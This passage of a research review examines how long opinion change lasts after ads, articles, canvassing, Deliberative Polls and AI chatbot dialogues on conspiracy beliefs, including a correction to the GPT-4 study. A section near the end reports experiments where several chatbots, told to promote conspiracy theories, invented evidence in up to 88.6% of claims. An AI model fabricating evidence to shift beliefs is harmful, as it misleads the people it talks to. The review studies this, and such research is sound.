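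Kalla and Broockman tested the canvassers' effects directly by showing everyone an opposing advertisement halfway through the follow-up surveys on transgender people. The difference between the treated and control groups was essentially the same afterwards, and the Miami experiment had produced a similar result. These tests show that the effect could survive one short opposing message, but a campaign of such messages, or a friend who keeps raising the subject, is much more pressure than that.

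### Why some effects last longer

The table shows the main results. "Unknown" means the researchers did not measure opinion straight after the contact, so nobody can calculate a retained share.

| Message | Contact | First measured effect | Last measurement | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Television advertisements, Texas | Up to three weeks of airtime | 4.73 percentage points, same week | Following week | None |
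| Opinion articles | 2 to 4 minutes' reading | 0.43 to 0.92 points on a 7-point scale, at once | 30 days | About half |
| Fact-checks | One correction | About 10 points, at once | More than two weeks | 34.3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Conversations on transgender people, Miami | About 10 minutes | More acceptance, 3 days | 3 months, still present | Unknown |
| Conversations on immigrants | About 11 minutes | 0.11 standard deviations, one week | 3 to 6 months, 0.08 | Unknown |

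The canvassers' results look the most stable partly because of when the surveys began. If Coppock and colleagues had first asked their readers for an opinion ten days after the article, they would have seen almost no decay over the next 20 days. The canvassing studies might have missed a similar early drop, so their fall from 0.11 to 0.08 can't be compared with the articles' loss of about half.

Length of contact explains little by itself. The full conversation about immigrants took 11 minutes and the version without stories took five, but they also differed in content. In the second experiment, conversations that included the participants' own stories lasted 10.5 minutes, against 7.7 for those with only the video, and the researchers detected no difference in effect. Repetition matters more, at least at first. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports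 an experiment in which 2,588 people received one or three messages about climate change. One week later, 32% of the effect remained after a single message, compared with 83% after three. By eight weeks the advantage of repetition had gone, and only 6% to 8% of people in either group remained persuaded.

Experiments give some support to the idea that active thinking makes opinion change last. Besides Chong and Druckman's instructions, Hill and colleagues list laboratory studies from the 1960s and 1970s that tried to produce lasting change, for instance by requiring people to write out their reactions, and say that these methods often worked. The canvassers ended by asking voters whether and why the conversation had changed their views. Kalla and Broockman expected this to help, but they didn't vary it, so its effect is unknown.

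Other explanations come from comparing studies. The view that information outlasts framing is based on differences between messages in Coppock's pooled experiments, and those messages may have differed in other ways. The researchers in the Texas experiment did not vary how much voters heard from Perry's opponents, so the experiment cannot show whether competing messages erased the effect or it would have faded anyway.

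The effect of how settled people's opinions already were is also hard to isolate. Hill and colleagues found that advertisements had larger immediate effects in the lower-level races than in the presidential one, but that these effects decayed faster and more completely. They argue that by the last weeks of a campaign, people who think carefully about politics have mostly chosen a candidate, so advertisements mainly sway voters whose opinions change easily and then change back. That is plausible, but the races also differed in many other ways. Coppock and colleagues also tested journalists, congressional staff and other professionals. The articles had smaller immediate effects on them than on the online workers, perhaps because the professionals had already heard the arguments.

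The opinion articles are probably the closest comparison for a single conversation with a chatbot that supplies facts and arguments. If half the chatbot's immediate effect remained a month later, it would have lasted about as well as the effect of an article that takes three minutes to read. To show that the conversation itself makes the effect last longer, researchers would need to give other people the same information as plain text and follow both groups on the same dates.

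## Deliberative Polls followed up months later

Taking part in a Deliberative Poll requires much more effort than reading an opinion article or talking to someone on the doorstep. The organisers survey a representative sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend of discussion in small moderated groups. Participants also question experts who disagree with one another, and they answer the same survey again at the end. If careful thought makes a change of mind last, changes made during a Deliberative Poll should last well.

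### A weekend in Dallas

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised the Deliberative Poll. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail the event with the fullest follow-up, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the United States spent Thursday to Sunday at a hotel in Dallas. They met in groups of about 13 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, and questioned a panel of experts on each subject. A control group of 844 answered the questionnaires but did not join the discussions.

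Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of these as extremely polarised, meaning that at least 15% of Democrats gave one extreme rating, at least 15% of Republicans gave the opposite one, and most others in each party who took a side leaned towards their party's extreme. By Sunday, the two parties' average ratings had moved closer together on 20 of the 26.

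Some of the changes were large. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in an online catalogue of public participation projects, average support for taking fewer refugees fell from 4.98 to 3.42. Average support for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 6.04 to 4.57, with the steepest drop among Democrats. The control group's views hardly changed.

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020, ten months after the event. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a policy score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were as follows.

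| Policy score, participants | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Participants kept about 30% of their shift on immigration and around 15% of their shifts on foreign policy and the economy. They ended slightly to the right of where they started on the environment. Only the small shift on health care lasted almost in full, though the control group may have drifted the same way in the first months of a pandemic.

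The overall score fell by 0.27 points over the weekend and was still 0.09 points below its starting level in July, so a third of the change remained when participants were compared only with their own earlier answers. Once Fishkin and colleagues accounted for changes in the control group, the lasting effect on policy views seemed to "wash out". CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a short summary from the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, describes the remaining difference from the control group as small but still significant. The journal article is the better authority, and on either account most of the effect had gone.

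The overall score also understates how much people initially changed their minds, because conservatives tended to move left and liberals tended to move right, and these movements partly cancel out in an average. But the narrowing between the parties did not last either. Participants' policy scores moved back towards where they had begun, and the warmer feelings towards the other party that they had when they left Dallas faded similarly.

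### A gap in voting a year later

In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, the researchers asked both groups how they intended to vote. In the control group, 44.6% chose Joe Biden and 40.8% chose Donald Trump, a gap of 3.8 points. Among participants, 59.5% chose Biden and 31.3% chose Trump, a gap of 28.2 points. Participants were also more likely to say they would vote for one of the two (91% versus 86%).

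This result is strange because political scientists generally think that people change their policy views more easily than their vote. Here the policy views had mostly gone back by July, but three months later the two groups differed greatly in their choice of candidate.

Fishkin and colleagues explain it as a "civic awakening", in which the weekend made people more engaged citizens and the engagement lasted after the particular opinions had faded. In the follow-up surveys, participants were more likely than the control group to be following the campaign closely and to agree that they had political opinions "worth listening to". They were also better at naming the parties that controlled the House and the Senate. That last difference did not appear straight after the weekend, so participants seem to have learned these facts by themselves during the following months.

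The idea is plausible and would matter for AI advisers too. A person could stop holding a conclusion reached with an adviser but keep paying attention to the subject, and a follow-up that only repeated the original question would miss this. But the evidence that the weekend caused the gap in voting is weaker than the size of the gap suggests.

### Who went to Dallas

The figures of 28.2 and 3.8 points measure how the groups intended to vote in October 2020, not how much either group had changed since 2019, so they include any difference that already existed between the groups.

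At the start, participants were 0.33 points more liberal than the control group on the policy score and more likely to have a university degree. The policy gap was larger than the 0.27 points by which the average participant moved over the weekend.

The way participants were selected explains how this could happen. According to Participedia, the survey organisation NORC drew a representative sample of voters and divided it at random into people it might invite and controls. In the first group, 2,741 people completed the initial questionnaire, and 526 of them went to Dallas, chosen by the organisers from those willing to go. The controls were not selected for their willingness to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers, so random assignment could not make them comparable with the participants, even though it had made the two original groups comparable.

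The organisers work hard to bring in reluctant people. At a webinar about a later event, someone asked whether people who agree to join are already open to changing their minds. The reply, published by the Stanford Woods Institute, was that NORC helps with practical obstacles and once sent someone to milk a participant's cow. That kind of help makes it easier for busy people to attend, but it doesn't bring in people who don't want to go.

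Fishkin and colleagues checked for several such differences. Before the event, participants and controls gave nearly the same answers about whether people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons and think clearly. The groups did not differ significantly on five of seven questions about general political knowledge. The differences between the groups were also about as large in later surveys as at the start, so dropout probably did not create the gap.

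They also used the control group to build a formula that predicted, from a person's answers in 2019, whether that person would choose Biden or Trump a year later. The answers covered income, education, party, policy score and opinions of both men, among other things. When they applied the formula to the participants, it was accurate for most, but those with policy scores between 3 and 5 were more likely to choose Biden than it predicted. The error was largest among those without a degree.

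This is the best evidence that the weekend had some effect on votes, because it allows for the known differences between the groups, though not for unknown ones. The votes of people in the middle of the scale are also the hardest to predict, so an unmeasured difference between volunteers and controls would show up there too. For a firm test, the organisers would have to find people willing to attend and then turn away a random half of them.

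The pandemic, which arrived between the event and the election, is another possible explanation. Ms. Magazine's *A Year-Long Experiment Attempted to See if Americans Can Agree on Politics* (2020) reported that participants were more likely to be disappointed with the government's response to it. Fishkin and colleagues found no difference between participants and controls who had started with the same policy views, so the weekend probably didn't change how people judged the response. The groups' different starting views could easily be mistaken for an effect of the event.

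### Testing the civic awakening

To test their explanation, Fishkin and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. Suppose the event makes people 10 percentage points likelier to follow the campaign closely, and following it closely makes a person 25 points likelier to vote. The effect that passes through following the campaign is the product of the two:

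$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b = 0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.025$$

The two inputs are invented, but the answer is close to the real estimate. The event raised the chance of voting by about 2.5 percentage points through attention to the campaign, by 1.2 points through the belief that one's opinions are worth hearing, and by 0.9 points through political knowledge.

None of these three had a clear effect on whether people intended to vote for Biden. Only the leftward shift in policy score over the weekend did, and it accounted for about 1.8 points, or about 6 points among people in the middle of the policy scale. Biden's support was 14.9 points higher among participants than among controls, so the civic awakening, as measured, explains only a small part of the difference.

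Even these estimates depend on two assumptions. The first is that, after adjusting for the characteristics the researchers measured, participants and controls were alike in every way that affects their votes. The uneven recruitment makes that doubtful. The second is that nothing unmeasured influenced both whether people followed the campaign and how they voted. Nobody assigned people at random to follow the campaign. Someone who came to dislike Trump in the spring of 2020 for unrelated reasons might have started following the news more closely and also decided to vote for Biden, and the analysis would count that vote as an effect of following the campaign.

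The shift in participants' policy views over the weekend is also an odd measure of civic awakening. Fishkin and colleagues use it to indicate how deeply a person deliberated, but they calculate it as the score before the event minus the score after it. A participant who thought hard therefore gets a negative value if they moved right and zero if they didn't move.

It is also unclear how a shift that had mostly disappeared by July could influence a vote in October. One possibility, which the study did not test, is that people warmed to the Democrats in the weeks after Dallas, while the arguments were fresh, and kept that opinion after their policy views had mostly reverted. This would resemble the running tally that some voters keep of their reactions to a candidate.

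Fishkin and colleagues offer one more piece of evidence that participants became more thoughtful voters. Policy scores predicted the vote more strongly among participants than among controls, and the difference was largest for the scores from July 2020. They infer that participants increasingly voted in line with their policy views. However, the difference was smallest for the scores from the end of the weekend. If people had voted on the judgments they formed in Dallas, it should have been largest for those scores.

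People often say they voted when they didn't, but this is a smaller worry because the mediation results hardly changed when the researchers used official voting records instead of self-reports.

### When software runs the discussion

Stanford's later events moved online and replaced human moderators with software. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, describes the platform. About ten people meet by video. The software keeps a queue of speakers, gives each one 45 seconds, prompts people who have been silent, and steps in when someone is abusive. It takes the group through a list of proposals, each with a few opening arguments for and against, and helps the group pick two questions for the experts. It also asks members to vote on whether they have covered both sides of a proposal.

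The AI here is a moderator rather than an adviser, so it does not recommend an answer or argue with anyone. People wrote the briefing materials, and the other arguments came from fellow participants and human experts. A moderator can still affect opinions, for example by drawing out a quiet person with an unusual view. But these events can show at most how long opinions last after an AI-moderated discussion between people, not how long people keep a conclusion after an AI has given them reasons for it.

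In one such event, more than 500 people deliberated on democratic reform for the equivalent of a weekend. The organisers surveyed them and a control group again about three months later. The table gives some results from the follow-up summary, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room*.

| Percentage of participants who | Before | Just after | Three months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
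| Would restore felons' voting rights on release | 50 | 65 | 58 |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49 | 72 | 59 |
| Support ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 |
| Support audits of a random sample of ballots | 57 | 64 | 64 |
| Think they have political opinions worth listening to | 65 | 75 | 74 |

Support for restoring felons' voting rights rose by 15 points and was still 8 points above its starting level three months later, so about half of the raw gain remained. Among Republicans, support rose from 35% to 57% and had fallen to 48% by the follow-up. The gain in support for ballot audits lasted in full.

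According to a footnote, the summary includes only policy changes that were still significant at three months when compared with the control group. This weakens the comparison with Dallas, where the figures look worse. Suppose an event shifts opinion on 40 proposals, and only ten of those shifts remain three months later. A report on the ten would make the event's effects look durable, although most of them were not. Half of the change on felons' voting rights remained, but that figure describes only that question, not the event as a whole. The summary also omits the control group's percentages, so readers can't properly calculate the share of change retained on any question.

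The last row of the table fits the pattern from Dallas. Participants' confidence in their political opinions persisted more than most of the opinions did.

### Back where they started, but not where they would have been

The climate and energy event of September 2021 used the same platform and was the largest Deliberative Poll yet, with 962 participants in 104 groups. Fishkin and colleagues report that participants changed their views significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. Democrats also became more willing to include new nuclear power plants in the energy mix. The researchers surveyed participants and a control group again in October 2022, just before the midterm elections.

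They again combined the polarised questions into a policy score, this time from 0 (most favourable to climate action) to 10 (least favourable). The table gives the average scores for the 845 participants and 574 controls who answered all three surveys.

| Climate policy score | Before | Just after | One year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 3.74 | 3.30 | 3.75 |
| Control group | 3.97 | 3.98 | 4.29 |

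After a year, the participants were back almost exactly where they had begun, but over the same year the control group had moved away from climate action by 0.32 points. The comparison between the two groups gives:

$$\text{immediate effect} = (3.30 - 3.74) - (3.98 - 3.97) = -0.45$$

$$\text{delayed effect} = (3.75 - 3.74) - (4.29 - 3.97) = -0.31$$

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{-0.31}{-0.45} \approx 0.69$$

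So about 69% of the effect remained. Dallas showed the reverse pattern, with participants' views still slightly different from their earlier ones but no longer different from the control group's. The climate figure calls for the same caution as the voting gap, because the participants and controls were separate samples from the same survey panel, weighted to match, and only the participants had agreed to spend many hours discussing climate policy. People willing to do that might have resisted the drift of 2022 even without the event.

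The effect on voting was harder to see than in 2020. Taking part did not make people more likely overall to want a Democratic Congress, but it seemed to strengthen the link between caring about climate change and supporting the Democrats. Participants who considered climate highly important to their vote were about 10% more likely to support a Democratic Congress than controls who felt the same, while those who considered it unimportant were 23% less likely than similar controls. Fishkin and colleagues did not find this pattern for crime or threats to democracy, which the groups had not discussed. That comparison is useful because a general difference between volunteers and controls might have appeared on those issues too.

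A mediation analysis suggests that greater worry and knowledge about climate change made the issue matter more to participants' votes a year later. But the estimated effects are at most about a tenth of a point on a 0-to-10 scale, and they rely on the same assumptions as before.

Another event brought together more than 400 first-time voters in July 2024, with follow-up surveys before and after that year's election. Siu's conference abstract, *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, reports "some persistent opinion changes", including more support for bipartisan solutions on energy. Many participants also said they felt more confident discussing complex policies. The abstract gives no figures, so it adds little to the estimates of how much opinion change lasts.

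### Does it matter if people change back?

In their 2024 article, Fishkin and colleagues argue that the return to earlier opinions is not a failure, because a Deliberative Poll is a way of consulting the public. Its purpose is to find out what people would think about an issue if they had engaged with the competing arguments, and the best time to ask is while those arguments are fresh. Afterwards "memories fade", and people go back to their usual friends and news sources and hear one-sided accounts of the same issues. A judgment can therefore be a good guide to policy even if the people who made it no longer hold it a year later.

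A later change of mind may not count against the conclusion people reached when they deliberated. If a juror has forgotten the evidence a year after a trial and now vaguely feels that the defendant was innocent, that gives us little reason to doubt the verdict. Timing can also make the later change irrelevant. Kasper Møller Hansen and Vibeke Normann Andersen studied a Deliberative Poll on adopting the euro that Denmark held a few weeks before its 2000 referendum. People who deliberate that close to a vote need to remember their reasons only until polling day.

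Fishkin and colleagues accept that the defence has a limit. If opinions mostly return to what they were, a weekend of discussion does little to create a society in which people usually think issues through. The civic awakening is therefore very important to their case.

The more serious difficulty is that the defence assumes arguments changed people's minds, when discussion can also change them in other ways. *Deliberative Distortions?* describes how group dynamics may lead members to converge on one attitude or become more extreme. Participants may also sense what the organisers hope to hear. Opinions that changed for these reasons would probably change back once people went home, just as opinions changed by arguments would if people forgot the arguments. The juror comparison works only if the jury followed the evidence, because if one forceful juror wore down the rest, their later doubts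 would count against the verdict.

Some features of the events reduce this worry. Participants answer in private and don't have to agree on anything. In the climate event, all 104 groups moved in broadly the same direction, according to answers published by the Stanford Woods Institute. If each group had simply followed its most forceful member, their directions should have varied more. But this doesn't rule out an influence common to all the groups, such as a slant in the briefing materials or the experts' answers.

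Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who received the information but did not discuss it changed their opinions little or not at all. They take this to show that people need discussion to weigh arguments properly, but we would expect the same result if much of the persuasion came from being with other people.

A study could separate these two explanations by bringing the same people back a year later, putting them in new groups with new moderators, and having them discuss the issues again. If they returned to their earlier conclusions, forgetting would be the most likely reason their views had changed in between. If they reached different conclusions, the first result may have depended more on the particular group or weekend. The follow-ups described here all relied on re-rating, so they don't show which would happen.

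Fishkin's defence could also apply to someone who talks to an AI adviser about a carbon tax on Monday and votes on the tax on Tuesday, but it would be harder to sustain. In a Deliberative Poll, people with opposing views check the briefing materials, rival experts answer questions, and other participants can object. In a private conversation, the AI adviser may be the only source of arguments on either side. If it leaves out the best objection to the tax, nobody else is there to raise it, and the voter's judgment on Tuesday will be one-sided, even though the conversation was recent.

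## Conspiracy beliefs two months after a dialogue with GPT-4

The best-known evidence that people keep conclusions they reached with an AI adviser comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which people who believed conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and had hardly recovered two months later. This would be unusually durable, since the opinion articles described earlier lost about half their effect within ten days.

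In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, attached a warning to it, and the researchers corrected their data. The main finding has held up so far. The figures below come from the 2024 manuscript unless described as corrected.

### The believer's own theory

In Study 1, run in January 2024, participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that a film studio staged the moon landings. They then described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis excluded people who did not describe a conspiracy theory or who rated theirs below 50.

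The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the remaining participants to discuss their theory with the model. They gave it each person's reasons and rating, and instructed it to persuade the person to stop believing the theory. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The other 40% had a similar conversation about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI and rated the same sentence again afterwards.

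Costello and his colleagues suspected that earlier attempts at debunking had failed because they were too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. A chatbot can respond to the reason a person gives, whereas someone writing a leaflet has to guess it.

Belief fell by 21.4% in the treated group and 1.0% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points. In Study 2, which was larger and left out the list of 15 theories, the difference was 12.3 points. These are big changes for a short conversation, but most believers did not become sceptics. The average rating in Study 1 started at about 84, so a fall of 21% left it near 66. Only 27.4% of treated participants ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

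The chatbot's claims seem to have been accurate. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of them and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, and the conversations did not reduce their belief. This is consistent with people responding to good evidence, but with so few such participants, the 95% interval for the effect runs from −39 to +52 points.

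### Who came back

The evidence of persistence comes only from Study 1, because the researchers recontacted only its participants. Of the 774 people in its original analysis, 631 answered again after ten days and 529 after two months, although a flow diagram in the manuscript gives the second number as 565. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reported that about 1,000 people took part in the follow-up, which is closer to the number who started the study. Costello said in the same article that more experiments were needed to replicate the lasting effect.

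The treated group's average belief differed by only 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and two months later. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −2.24 to 2.31, so even at the worse end, the group had regained only about two points of belief on average.

That comparison follows only the treated group, which could make the effect look more durable than it was. The study admitted only people who gave their theory a high rating, and some of them had probably rated it higher that day than they usually would. Their later ratings would tend to fall anyway (regression to the mean), which could hide a real recovery of belief. Costello and colleagues therefore also compared the treated and control groups at each survey.

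Their results for other conspiracy theories suggest how large this problem might be. For the well-known theories that a participant had rated above 50 at the start, excluding the one under discussion, belief fell by 9.39 points in the treated group. It also fell by 3.32 points in the control group, who had only been chatting about things like firefighters and pets. At two months the difference between the groups was 5.34 points, which allows a rough estimate of the retained share:

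$$\text{retained share} \approx \frac{5.34}{9.39 - 3.32} = \frac{5.34}{6.07} \approx 0.88$$

This is high, but the interval around 5.34 runs from 2.29 to 8.40, so the effect might have shrunk by well over half or not at all. The two differences also do not come from exactly the same people.

The result is also less certain because some people missed the follow-up. The researchers repeated their analysis assuming that 14% of participants had failed to return and had gone back to their original beliefs, and they still found an effect of 12.7 points. But they also report in the manuscript that 32.1% of the treated group missed the two-month survey. Even if all of those people had lost the whole effect and the rest had kept it, the average would be about 0.68 × 16.8, or 11.4 points, which is about two thirds of the full effect.

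The follow-up surveys repeated the belief ratings but did not ask for reasons, so they can't show whether participants had reconsidered their beliefs or only rated them again. Participants' comments in the conversations can also be hard to interpret. One praised the chatbot for giving the first answer that had ever made "real, logical, sense", and called it helpful in concluding "rather the Illuminati is actually real". If this person meant "whether", they may have given up the theory, but the comment could also mean that they still believed it.

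### The warning and the corrected data

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about possible problems with an article while the journal investigates them. According to Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned of inconsistencies that made some of the published values hard to reproduce. They found that the analysis code had not applied the same screening rules as the article described, and that an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

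Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 29 September 2026. According to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2 passed the screening, compared with 774 and 1,553 in the manuscript. Of the corrected total of 2,094, 2,044 rated their theory both before and after the conversation. The revised summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20% and an effect that remained after two months, but it gives no new effect sizes in points or follow-up numbers. *Science* does not appear to have corrected the article itself by early December 2026.

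Most of the reduction in sample size was in Study 2, which had no follow-up. Study 1 shrank by only 26 people, so the correction alone probably did not overturn the finding that the effect persisted.

Independent replication supports the immediate effect more than the two-month result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article does not mention a later survey in either experiment, so it's unclear whether anyone outside the original team has replicated the two-month result.

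### Why the conversations change minds

Costello and his colleagues believe that participants thought seriously about the chatbot's arguments, because the change lasted and spread to conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed with it. They also had GPT-4 rate the transcripts. Its ratings suggested that the chatbot relied heavily on evidence for other explanations in 83% of conversations and used emotional appeals much less. They did not systematically check these ratings against human judgment.

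Transcripts can't show which part of what the chatbot offered worked, so in *Just the facts* (2025) the same three researchers tested eight versions of the treatment on 1,297 people. The effect still appeared in most versions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by presenting a lot of relevant facts. Researchers have also tested this explanation on political opinions.

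*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 955 people that tested whether it matters that the facts come from a machine. An AI wrote the messages, but participants could perceive their conversation partner as either an AI or a human. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that the change in belief did not depend on which they perceived. If people don't discount an argument because an AI made it, there is no reason to expect a sleeper effect, in which an argument becomes more persuasive over time as people stop discounting it for its source.

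Trust may still matter. In the 2024 study, people who trusted generative AI and institutions more tended to change their minds more. But trust wasn't randomly assigned, and trusting people may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

Two experiments on election fraud compared giving people reasons with simply telling them that their belief is false. The participants in *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), by Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, were 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. One chatbot tailored its fact-checking to the information behind a person's claim, and another to the person's values. Both reduced confidence in the claims more than an unrelated conversation or a short statement that the claim was incorrect, and their effects did not differ significantly.

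The conversations worked better than the short statement, so the reasons given in them probably contributed something beyond the verdict. Participants may still have taken the facts on trust, even if they understood how those facts bore on the conclusion. Someone who reads that courts examined and rejected a particular fraud claim can see why this counts against the claim, but is unlikely to look up the rulings during the conversation.

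### New events and new theories

Researchers have since tried similar conversations with other models and topics. In an experiment with 1,224 US adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief in the theory and improved attitudes towards Jews among people who had started with unfavourable ones.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes two experiments on theories that were only days old. The first, with 472 people, followed the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042 people, followed the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All participants held conspiratorial views about the event. Some discussed those views with a chatbot, while control participants either discussed an unrelated subject or read a fact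 sheet. In both experiments, belief was significantly lower after the chatbot conversations.

The later follow-up produced a weaker result, which the researchers now describe more cautiously. An earlier version of *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* covered only the Trump experiment, for which it reported 789 participants. It said that, two months later, treated people were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about a second attempt on Trump's life. The 2026 version calls the evidence from one to two months later "suggestive". Treated people had lower belief in different conspiracy theories in some analyses but not in others.

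This follow-up covered different theories from the ones people had discussed, so it does not measure a retained share. In one respect it is a harder test than re-rating the original theory, because people cannot answer a question about a new event by remembering what the chatbot said about the old one. If treated people were more sceptical, they must have carried over something more general, perhaps a habit of asking for evidence or a lower opinion of conspiracy theories in general.

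In the 2024 study, participants rated three true conspiracies, including one about the tobacco industry, as well as the 15 false theories. If the conversation had only made people warier of all such claims, they would have doubted the true ones too. Better judgment would have widened the gap between their belief in the true theories and the false ones. That gap grew by 1.46 points more in the treated group than in the control group, but the interval (−0.04 to 2.95) includes zero. This is at best a hint of better judgment, and it comes from ratings made straight after the conversation.

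### When the chatbot argues for the conspiracy

If chatbots change minds by supplying facts and arguments, they might do it equally well when the facts are invented. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated its truth between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the studies, the chatbot's instructions allowed it to make up evidence.

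The table shows the average before-and-after change in belief on the 0-to-100 scale, and how many of the chatbot's factual claims were false when it argued for the theory. There was no control group, because people who discussed an unrelated topic in earlier experiments had barely changed their ratings.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
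| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The first two versions of GPT-4o raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory when arguing for it about as much as they lowered it when arguing against it. A seventh model, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote the theory and often argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points even among people assigned to hear the case in favour.

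People did not seem to notice that the case for the conspiracy was worse. In the first study, they rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and said they learned more from them. Their trust in AI also rose more after the arguments for the theories. This preference may not hold generally, because the paper's comparison across all four studies favours the chatbots that argued against the theories.

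These results weaken the case for treating persuasion as a sign of good reasons. Someone can follow an argument carefully and still be misled by false premises, which a participant has little chance to check in the middle of a chat. A change in belief that spreads to other theories is no better evidence of good reasons. When chatbots argued for a conspiracy theory in the first study, belief in theories they had not mentioned rose too. In 2024 Costello and his colleagues had taken a similar fall in belief in other theories as evidence that people had thought the arguments through.

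Checking each claim would only partly protect people from being misled. Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims cut the rise in belief by about two thirds, partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory while gathering accurate facts. But belief still rose by 4.6 points on average. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the average rise was 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A chatbot can mislead with true statements by picking the suspicious details and leaving out the ordinary explanation, and a person who verified every sentence might not discover the omission.

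The case against a conspiracy theory did have some larger effects than the case for it. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the fourth study, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points among people who heard the case against it. Among those who heard the case for it, the proportion rose by at most 8.8 points with any model, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

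People who had raised their private rating were often not ready to argue for the theory in public. They may have held the new belief weakly or worried about looking foolish. Writing a post is closer to making an argument than rating a belief on a slider is, but the researchers scored only which side each post took, not its reasons.

### What happened to the raised beliefs

Before leaving, everyone assigned to hear the case for a conspiracy theory read a notice that the AI might have used false or invented information. They then talked to a new chatbot that had the full transcript and rebutted the false claims in it. Belief fell by 19.2 points from its raised level in the first study, ending 5.8 points below where it had started, and by 15.4 points in the second, ending 3.2 points below.

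One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. Confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. The participant may have responded sensibly to better evidence, or may have agreed with whichever chatbot spoke last. We can't tell which from the ratings, because every correction came last and argued in the same direction.

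The reversal is still encouraging, since people sometimes keep a belief after learning that its evidence was false. But Costello and colleagues measured it in the same session and describe no later survey. Nobody knows how long the raised beliefs would have lasted without a correction, and leaving people misled for two months to find out would be hard to justify. The 2024 study found that belief stayed lower for two months, but there is no comparable finding for conclusions that a chatbot supported with falsehoods.

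Researchers could ethically survey the people they have already corrected two months later, to check whether their agreement with the false claims has risen since the correction. In the sleeper-effect experiments, agreement was most likely to rise later when people absorbed the arguments first and then learned that they were unreliable. The notice in these studies also came after the arguments. However, the second chatbot answered the false claims one by one, which the editor's note in the sleeper-effect experiments did not do, and this should leave people with fewer convincing arguments to remember.

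## Political opinions one month and ten months after talking to a chatbot

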